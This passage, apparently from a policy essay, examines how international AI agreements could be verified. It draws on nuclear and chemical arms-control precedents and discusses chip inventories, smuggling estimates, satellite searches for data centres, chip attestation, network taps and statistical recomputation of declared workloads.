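If every detector should finish at 1,000 and a warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one point, the host presets the detector there to 700. The inspector then reads 1,000 at every point, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the design. A dummy that let 450 neutrons through at that point would produce a reading of 1,150.

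Researchers have tried the technique on ordinary metal objects, but no treaty uses it. Field exercises have mostly dealt with the easier question of whether an item is non-nuclear. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes a mock inspection by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, under an imaginary agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near bases. Inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that items were not nuclear.

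The warhead test is the closest precedent for inspecting a secret model, because inspectors get an answer about an object whose details they never see. Checking for a match is even easier with software, since a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, can show that two copies of a model are identical without revealing the weights. But the warhead test also depends on a reference that both sides accept as the real thing, and nobody has an equivalent for "a model able to design a pathogen". Two such models could have entirely different weights. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would also mostly want to confirm that something prohibited is absent, whereas inspectors of a dismantlement treaty want to confirm that the warhead is present.

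### Counting plutonium and missing a programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each state measures what its plants receive, produce, ship and lose, then reports the figures. IAEA inspectors test the reports, and they also compare each plant with the design that the state has submitted, as an NTI tutorial explains. The calculation for a plant over a given period is

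material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured plutonium is never exactly zero, because nobody can perfectly measure plutonium dissolved in acid or stuck in pipes. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, that uncertainty amounts to 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. Cameras and seals partly compensate for this. Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers, but the computing done on them is harder to count because it leaves no material to measure afterwards.

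Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in buildings that IAEA inspectors had no right to enter at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting. The IAEA now distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its framework for AI on that distinction.

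The IAEA's main response to Iraq was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry and allow short-notice visits to any building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may also swab surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, which can remain for years after a state has removed the equipment. But the protocol binds only the states that accept it, and Iran had not done so in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that IAEA inspectors then visited and found violations. Inspectors made their discoveries in Iraq after it lost a war, and in Iran after outsiders exposed the work.

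*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds an argument against copying the IAEA for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without being as capable as the people they inspect. For example, a technician can analyse a swab without knowing how to enrich uranium. But someone judging whether a model can design a dangerous virus must be able to tell a good design from a bad one, and may need help from an equally strong model. The objection is strongest against rules on capability and weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count without this expertise.

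### Short-notice visits and covered equipment

Verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is more like verifying limits on AI, because ordinary chemical companies make substances that can also go into weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, routinely visits declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. According to Wasil and colleagues, this inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse it.

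By 2025 no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared looking foolish if inspectors found nothing, or provoking a request in return. When Syria, a member since 2013, used chemical weapons and obstructed the inspectorate, the other members suspended some of its rights instead of requesting a challenge inspection. The power to inspect anywhere may still deter some cheating, but nobody can show how much.

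Managed access made this power acceptable to governments. It lets the host shield secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. The convention's verification annex allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals or their breakdown products, which protects the recipes of lawful products. Inspectors may have to enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

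The restricted chemical test is a precedent for the pass-or-fail reports on computing jobs that Harack and colleagues think engineers could approximate. Other parts of managed access work poorly for AI. A chemical company can log off its computers to protect unrelated secrets, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers. The annex also lets the host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach its border before admitting them to the site. Removing every trace of a nerve agent from a plant in that time is difficult, but a technician can erase a model and its records in an afternoon.

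### How 31 agreements compare

Verification has not always been strictest for the most dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala, Sweden, during a two-day research event in April 2026. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
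- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or reject them
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life it covers

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, automatic inspections and coverage of the life cycle each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two features have lower weights.

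START I, New START's predecessor, scored highest, at 58.69. New START scored 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, scored 18.82. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. For example, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights scored 36.47, above the high-risk average.

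Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that rivals with equal incentives and capabilities could demand rigorous checks of each other. This explanation fits the American–Soviet treaties but not the Iran deal, under which inspectors went to Iran but not to the six powers on the other side. The scores also depend on the chosen weights, which is why the team published a tool for changing them. More importantly, the scores measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what inspectors do. New START ranks second even though no inspections took place in its last five years.

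For AI, the team expects reporting duties and agreed triggers for further checks to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. This is plausible, but in the same study the team identifies depth of access as one of the two features that matter most when states are likely to cheat. An agreement limited to the more feasible measures would therefore be weakest in those cases, when the parties would need it most.

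### Which IAEA tools would work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, considering both model development and computing hardware. She judged how technically difficult each equivalent would be, what institutions it would need, who would support it and how soon it could start.

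| IAEA tool | What it does | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | Collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and other public material twice a day, and tags it for analysts to check | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High feasibility: researchers could build it without any state's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Lets states report more than they must, such as extra trade data, and more often | Developers publish incidents, audits and detailed results of safety tests | Medium: companies already publish some of this but must agree to do more |
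| Physical Inventory Listing | Requires an itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of all chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment in a data centre | Low: it needs an international body with power to demand it |

The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Krawec mostly considers what could begin soon. For checking rival states, the tools would rank in nearly the reverse order. A government hiding a weapons project can keep it out of newspapers and voluntary reports. A compulsory inventory would at least force the government to lie in a document that inspectors could test, but that tool has the poorest prospects. Krawec is also thinking of reporting by companies, which, unlike military laboratories, have customers and regulators to reassure.

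Her broader recommendation is more convincing. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from other sources, so a state that cheats has to keep all three consistent. An inspectorate for AI could similarly compare a declared chip inventory with what inspectors find in the building and with shipping records. This would make false declarations riskier even if no single source were reliable.

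### What an AI inspectorate could reuse

Declarations are the part of earlier arms-control practice that is easiest to apply to AI. A state could list its data centres and chips, and give each chip a unique identifier, as New START's parties did with their missiles. Any false entry would then be a breach, whatever the chips were being used for. The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows that inspectors would also need some right to visit undeclared sites.

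An annual quota of inspections would reassure the host state by limiting how often foreign inspectors could come. Negotiators would have to choose the number politically, as they tried to in 1963, but the number needed would depend on how much harm one hidden site could do. A quota adequate for a limit on total computing power could be far too small for a ban on designing pathogens.

Managed access would also carry over, but protecting the host's secrets would be harder than it was in chemical inspections. The War on the Rocks essay warns that AI can extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the host released it. A series of simple reports that the chips had obeyed the rules might reveal a laboratory's schedule when combined with satellite pictures and hiring records. The essay therefore calls for the host to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but it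 acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against another state's intelligence services.

Inspectors checking for prohibited uses of AI would have no physical signature to detect. Neutron measurements can reveal that a canister meant to hold one warhead holds three, and a speck of enriched uranium can reveal past enrichment at a plant that has already closed. A chip keeps no such trace of past jobs, so inspectors would need a trustworthy record made during each job, on a machine owned by the suspected state.

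## Finding and counting a state's AI computing facilities

Inspectors have to know that a chip exists before they can ask for a record of what it did. A state that wanted to break a limit on computing would use chips missing from the inspectors' list, so the list has to be nearly complete. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor data centres but expect to learn more by tracking chips from the factory. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a state can spread a training run across many small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar view in *How to Catch a GPU*, concluding that the search for hidden sites is the first kind of check to fail as forbidden projects get smaller.

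### What a state would declare

A declaration would list every site with more than an agreed number of AI chips, its owner and power supply, and the model and serial number of each chip. The state would also report any chips it bought, moved or scrapped. Negotiators would have to settle who lists rented chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts both the chips inside China and those it can rent abroad. If a foreign tenant rented a cluster in Malaysia, both the tenant's government and Malaysia could leave it out of their declarations unless the treaty required one of them to list it.

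A state can declare its AI sites without giving inspectors access, but a list of its largest sites would help a rival choose targets for spying or attack. The state can also leave out any site it wants to hide, and published research can't fill the gaps. The US Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese AI systems are a lower bound because they cover only systems that researchers have verified.

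### Comparing declared chips with production and sales

Inspectors could calculate how many chips a state ought to have, much as the IAEA does with plutonium:

expected chips = chips made at home + imports − exports − scrapped chips.

To check a state's declared chip count, inspectors would need manufacturers' sales records, customs data and, for chips made domestically, access to the factories. If the records implied two million chips and the state had declared 1.5 million, it would have to explain the difference.

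AI chips are easier to count because few companies supply the key inputs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much of these inputs the leading chip designers use each quarter, according to its *FAQ* on chip components. Inspectors with the real figures could compare inputs with output. If a company bought enough memory for a million chips but reported making 800,000, it would have to account for the remaining memory.

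Outsiders can already estimate Nvidia's output fairly well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from Nvidia's quarterly revenue and estimated prices, then compares the result with the company's statement that it had shipped seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. Chinese-made chips are harder to count because they may never cross a border, but there are fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore learn a good deal about Huawei's output from memory shipments, although some of that memory is apparently smuggled.

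American export controls have tested how well a government can track chips in practice, with poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) The central estimate would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI extrapolated from these known cases by assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. That assumption is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

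Other estimates agree with Epoch AI's, but this is only partly reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI had borrowed much of CNAS's method for estimating sales inside China. ChinaTalk estimated all the computing power available to China at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A day later, it published a second estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much China's AI industry needed. The second estimate was made with the first figure already known, and ChinaTalk admitted that it involved much more guessing.

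Mismatches between records have been more useful than totals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled.

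A treaty would help investigators by giving Beijing a duty to report these chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so Beijing currently has no reason to help. A government that meant to cheat could still use the same brokers. Tracking each new chip from the factory would stop the problem from growing, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but inspectors would still have to find the chips that a state had hidden before the treaty began. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so the hidden chips would gradually matter less in a race to build the largest model, but they could still run a model that helps design a pathogen.

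### Counting chips at declared sites

Counting chips by hand requires access to the building but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe inspectors who visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their report, this could start almost immediately. Seals on the server cabinets would reduce the need for recounts. If a seal is intact and the camera footage has no gaps, the cabinet should contain the same chips as before.

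At a large site, inspectors would probably test a random sample of chips. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips but has replaced some with dummies. If 1,000 are dummies, inspectors who test 300 chips have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 16 are dummies, which is two servers' worth, the chance is about 5 per cent.

A single visit cannot show that chips will stay where inspectors saw them. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes an order of 2,400 chips worth $120 million. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted.

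Inspectors could also check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The host would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't have to let anyone in. But each chip signs its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. MIRI's summary adds that manufacturers did not design current chips to withstand an attacker with a state's resources.

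### Searching for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey by Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by how much access they need, from those a state can use alone to those that depend on rules about the host's hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten found that neither this survey nor seven other proposals established the smallest site at which the methods would work.

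Satellite imagery is the strongest unilateral method for finding large sites. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment around the building or on the roof. They also usually have a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database uses these features to distinguish AI sites from warehouses, then estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

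Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much satellite images can reveal about a Chinese site. Analysts followed this data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Coloured streaks in the images indicated that one building's fans were moving, and cars were parked outside another, so they judged that both buildings were operating. By August 2026 they estimated the site's capacity at 170 megawatts (MW) and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chip estimate also relied on company statements, the type of chip and a reported figure for how full the racks were. If they had assumed H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, the same power would have implied about 120,000 chips.

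Work on Huawei's Horinger site began openly, with an official ceremony. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Even so, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellites as one of several layers of verification, which seems about right.

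Satellites become much less useful below about 10 MW, the power that some 10,000 H100s need. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling. A 10 MW site needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. They cite an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all of those below. They acknowledge that this was a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

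Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres draw steady power, unlike most offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these. Inspectors would also need to get the records from the power company, which the suspected state may own.

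Procurement records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, since someone has to buy the chips, generators and cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If so, the largest hidden cluster could contain no more than about a million chips, which is still a very high limit. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't always reveal which building they are in.

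These figures mostly describe sites that nobody tried to hide. A state could put a data centre underground, disguise it as another kind of industrial site or divide it among several places. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state would have difficulty hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They rate whether each search method would work but don't give a probability of detection. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that a hidden underwater site is less likely than a hidden site on land. They expect satellites to be most useful while an underwater site is being built or maintained, and sensors to have much more trouble detecting it once it is running. Searches should therefore begin before a treaty takes effect,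 while a state might still be building.

### Insiders, interviews and spies

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. One reason to give satellite images this smaller role is that an insider can report a site of any size and describe what happens inside it. None of the three layers requires new technology, but the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear.

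The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87 per cent when 200 people know and 18 per cent when 20 know. A government would probably also choose those 20 for their loyalty. Whistleblowers are therefore most likely to expose large projects, which satellites might find anyway.

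Whistleblowers would need a reporting channel that their employer and the police could not monitor, and the treaty would have to guarantee that using it was not a crime. A government hiding a weapons project might well punish them anyway, so protecting them could require moving them and their families out of the country.

Inspectors can interview people only with the host state's consent. They would want to choose whom they question, see each person without officials present, and compare the answers. This might expose people whose stories don't match, but probably not a small group that has rehearsed. Intelligence services can intercept messages or recruit an insider without the state's consent, but other governments may find it hard to check what those services report.

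### How many chips a forbidden project needs

How much all this matters depends on the size of the project. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, slightly fewer than in the earlier example of 16 chips, because large clusters lose more time to communication. Suppose also that each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. This is close to the estimate by Teague and colleagues of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. The number of chips needed is then

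chips = total operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × seconds available).

A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 145,000 chips.

| Job | Chips | Power | Chance of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW | Good, unless the state conceals it very well |
| Training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 2,900 | 4 MW | Poor by satellite; better through sales records or insiders |
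| The same run over a year | 800 | 1.1 MW | Poor; from outside it could pass for an ordinary commercial building |
| Running a finished open-weight model with a trillion weights | 8 to 16 | 11 to 22 kW | Close to none without an informant |

The project in the second row would use more than twice the computation needed to train DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese open-weight model, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The last row needs little hardware because someone else has already trained the model. Two servers with eight H100s each can together hold a trillion weights in memory, as can one server with newer chips.

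Facility searches can therefore constrain a state that wants to train a leading model in secret. It would need a very large building or many smaller ones, and the project might involve thousands of people. In response to the objection that states would cheat, MIRI argues that its proposed agreement would make large covert projects hard to hide. That is a fair answer for large projects, though errors in the initial count would weaken it. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for nine training runs of the largest size in the table at once.

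The searches would reveal very little about a small team using a finished model for weapons work. Two servers would fit in an ordinary room and draw about as much power as nine electric kettles. They would also stay within the 16 unmonitored H100s that MIRI's draft agreement allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000, which a state laboratory could easily afford. The exemption could also help someone train a model. A run at the draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 290 chips for 100 days, or 18 clusters of 16 if the clusters could exchange data fast enough. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft had not dealt adequately with such distributed training. Lowering the chip limit would make this training harder, but a limit low enough to catch a single server would mean registering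 the equipment of a great many universities, hospitals and small companies.

### Whether AI agents would need many chips

Someone could reply that one copy of a model answering questions isn't much of a threat. On this view, a state would gain a serious advantage only by running thousands of AI agents at once, for instance to search for weaknesses in another country's networks or to do the work of a research institute. Running that many agents would again take many chips, which inspectors could look for.

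The reply is partly right. Suppose an agent reads and writes 50 words or parts of words a second, using a model that performs two trillion operations for each, so it needs 10^14 operations a second. Chips usually do less useful work when running a model than when training one. If each chip manages 10^14 operations a second, a quarter of the earlier rate, each agent would occupy one chip. Ten thousand agents would then need 10,000 chips and 14 MW, enough for satellites to have a reasonable chance of finding the site if the state hadn't hidden it.

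But many large open-weight models use only a small share of their weights for each word. If the share is 5 per cent, 10,000 agents could run on about 500 chips and 0.7 MW, in a building that attracts no attention. Hardware is also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same raw computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A state with more time could also run fewer agents for longer.

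The reply is even weaker for biological weapons, because a small team can test only a limited number of designs in the laboratory. A hundred AI agents might produce more ideas than the team could use, and even on the less favourable assumption of one chip per agent, they would need only a hundred chips.

For a large cyber operation, the number of agents matters more, but a state might not need a hidden building to run them. It could run 10,000 agents on a tenth of the chips in a declared 100,000-chip data centre, even after inspectors had counted every chip and sealed every cabinet.

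## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors who have counted and sealed the chips in a data centre still need to know what the operator does with them. The usual proposal starts with a register of each job, the chips it used and when it used them. Inspectors then check that the entries are true and that they account for all the time the chips were available. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The ten thousand hidden agents in the earlier example would use 7.2 million of them. To hide those hours, the operator would have to leave them out of the register, record them as idle time or enter them under another job.

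Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring compute to verify compliance with rules on large training runs in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model). Scher and Thiergart cite him for the idea of re-running part of the declared work. Two reports in July 2025 developed such ideas into designs for whole inspection systems. One of them, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, covers both training and the use of finished models, but only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Three of its six layers of verification rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The other three are security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power. According to the report, any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself.

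Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given number of chips could do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. Their design puts special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and requires a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse secret records without revealing them.

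### Attestation by the chip

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the software or model it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in each chip and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only software with an approved signature. Engineers call this secure boot.
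3. The chip computes a hash of the program and the model loaded onto it.
4. An inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so the operator can't reuse an old statement.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved programs and models.

The inspector learns which approved model was running but nothing about its weights. Nvidia already offers Confidential Computing, which runs programs in a sealed area of the chip that the machine's operator can't read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that security features in chips will eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

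The drawback is that both states have to trust the chip. Its designer or manufacturer could build in a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the chip sign false statements or leak its contents. China would worry about backdoors in American chips, and the United States would worry about them in Huawei's. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, an unsigned news item, links Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology to a rebuke Nvidia drew in 2025, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

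Researchers disagree about whether engineers can solve the backdoor problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats it as a research task that includes scanning finished chips to check that their layout matches the design. Cankaya is much less hopeful in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that MIRI published in June 2026. Cankaya points to researchers who made a backdoor by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change added no circuits and was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers have also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

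Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make AI chips that two rivals can both trust. This looks like good advice for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Attestation is closer to practical use where the parties already trust the manufacturer, such as when a government checks its own companies. Even then, the operator could try to extract the keys, as with location checks.

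### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could record the data that enters and leaves the AI chips instead of relying on the chips themselves. They could do this with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable and are already common in finance and telecommunications. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to record and timestamp its network traffic.

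In Cankaya's system, a tap on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world continuously computes hashes of the traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic and a manifest listing which job each part of it belongs to. If the operator later changes a single character in the records, they will no longer match the hashes.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The inspectors supply the tap, and the operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends out and recalculates the hashes to check that they contain no stolen data. The operator also relays the signal through its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light. The inspectors get a copy of the relayed signal, so they can tell whether the operator has altered it. Both sides need to examine only simple optical parts, such as two glass fibres fused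 together to split a beam. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tap in more detail.

A tap can also go on the cables between the chips, where it captures the intermediate numbers of a computation. This gives stronger evidence, but the traffic is much heavier, so the equipment costs more. Traffic at the edge of the data centre is mostly questions, answers and files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that a tap there doesn't directly prevent hidden work. The tap does make it harder for the operator to get the results out.

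The results might still leave by radio, through the power lines or with someone who carries them out. Guards and searches can deal with people carrying them out. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep the other leaks below the level of kilobits a second much more easily than they could eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a genetic sequence of 30,000 letters, at two bits a letter, would take one minute. Limiting leaks to that rate could therefore stop a state from removing a secretly trained model but not from removing a weapon design.

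Ordinary taps are mature products, but a version for rival states is still at the design stage. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require the filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic to be a fixed circuit, and nobody has built one that way yet. It is also unclear how a tap could reliably raise an alarm if the operator attacked it.

### Recomputing part of the work

The hashes only prevent the operator from changing its account later. To find out whether the account was true in the first place, inspectors can repeat some of the jobs, which researchers call recomputation. Cankaya's version takes place in a sealed room at the operator's site:

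1. The inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and send them into the room.
2. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes, together with the model and the settings it used. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the operator has failed.
3. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each have their own set of computers in the room, and each set repeats the job.
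4. The fast chips that repeat the job don't receive the result the operator declared, so a rigged chip can't simply copy it.
5. Small, simple processors compare the new results with the declared ones. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

Each side needs to trust only its own small processor. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes the aim of such techniques as proving that the right program ran on the right data without showing the data to the other side. Here, though, the inspectors' computers would handle the host's models and customer records. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter.

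Another difficulty is that an AI model often gives different outputs when run again on the same input. Chips round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference may change one word in an answer, which then changes the words that follow. If inspectors tolerate such mismatches, an operator can use them to hide information.

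*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the difficulty of repeating a computation exactly among the problems for which it outlines solutions. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible without slowing the original work. The operator would have to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated the approach on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, with software that was not built for speed. A less demanding method, DiFR, uses statistics to judge whether an answer is consistent with the declared model.

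A cryptographic proof could eventually replace the sealed room. For each chosen job, the operator would provide a zero-knowledge proof, like the one for warheads, that the declared model produced the declared answer. These proofs are still very slow to generate. Cankaya cites a test in which an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 words or parts of words. The pass itself should take less than a second. Even so, 28 such chips could produce 3,000 of these proofs in a day, which might be enough for a useful sample.

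### How many jobs to recompute

Suppose the operator has misreported a share f of the recorded segments of work, and inspectors recompute n segments chosen at random. Their chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the segments and inspectors recompute 3,000, the chance is about 95 per cent.

| Segments recomputed | 1% misreported | 0.1% misreported | 0.01% misreported |
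|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the data centre, so inspectors don't need a bigger sample for a bigger site. Cankaya presents this as an advantage. But a violation that takes up 0.1 per cent of a site's work involves more computation at a bigger site, and weapons work may need very little.

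The earlier example involved a thousand forbidden conversations of ten thousand words each. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^14 useful operations a second, could handle about 1.3 billion conversations of that length in a month. If the operator disguised the forbidden thousand as something else, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of including one. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would have to recompute 3.9 million conversations, which is 0.3 per cent of the month's work, or roughly what 300 of the chips could do in that time. Cankaya would like verification to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, so this might be affordable if recomputation were nearly as fast as the original work.

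These figures hold only if the records are complete, the selection is random and the comparison is reliable. Random selection is probably the easiest of these to get right, as long as the operator hands over its hashes before it can know which ones the inspectors will pick. If the comparison detects only half of the false segments, the 95 per cent in the example falls to 78 per cent. If it also wrongly rejects one honest segment in 10,000, an honest operator has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 checks.

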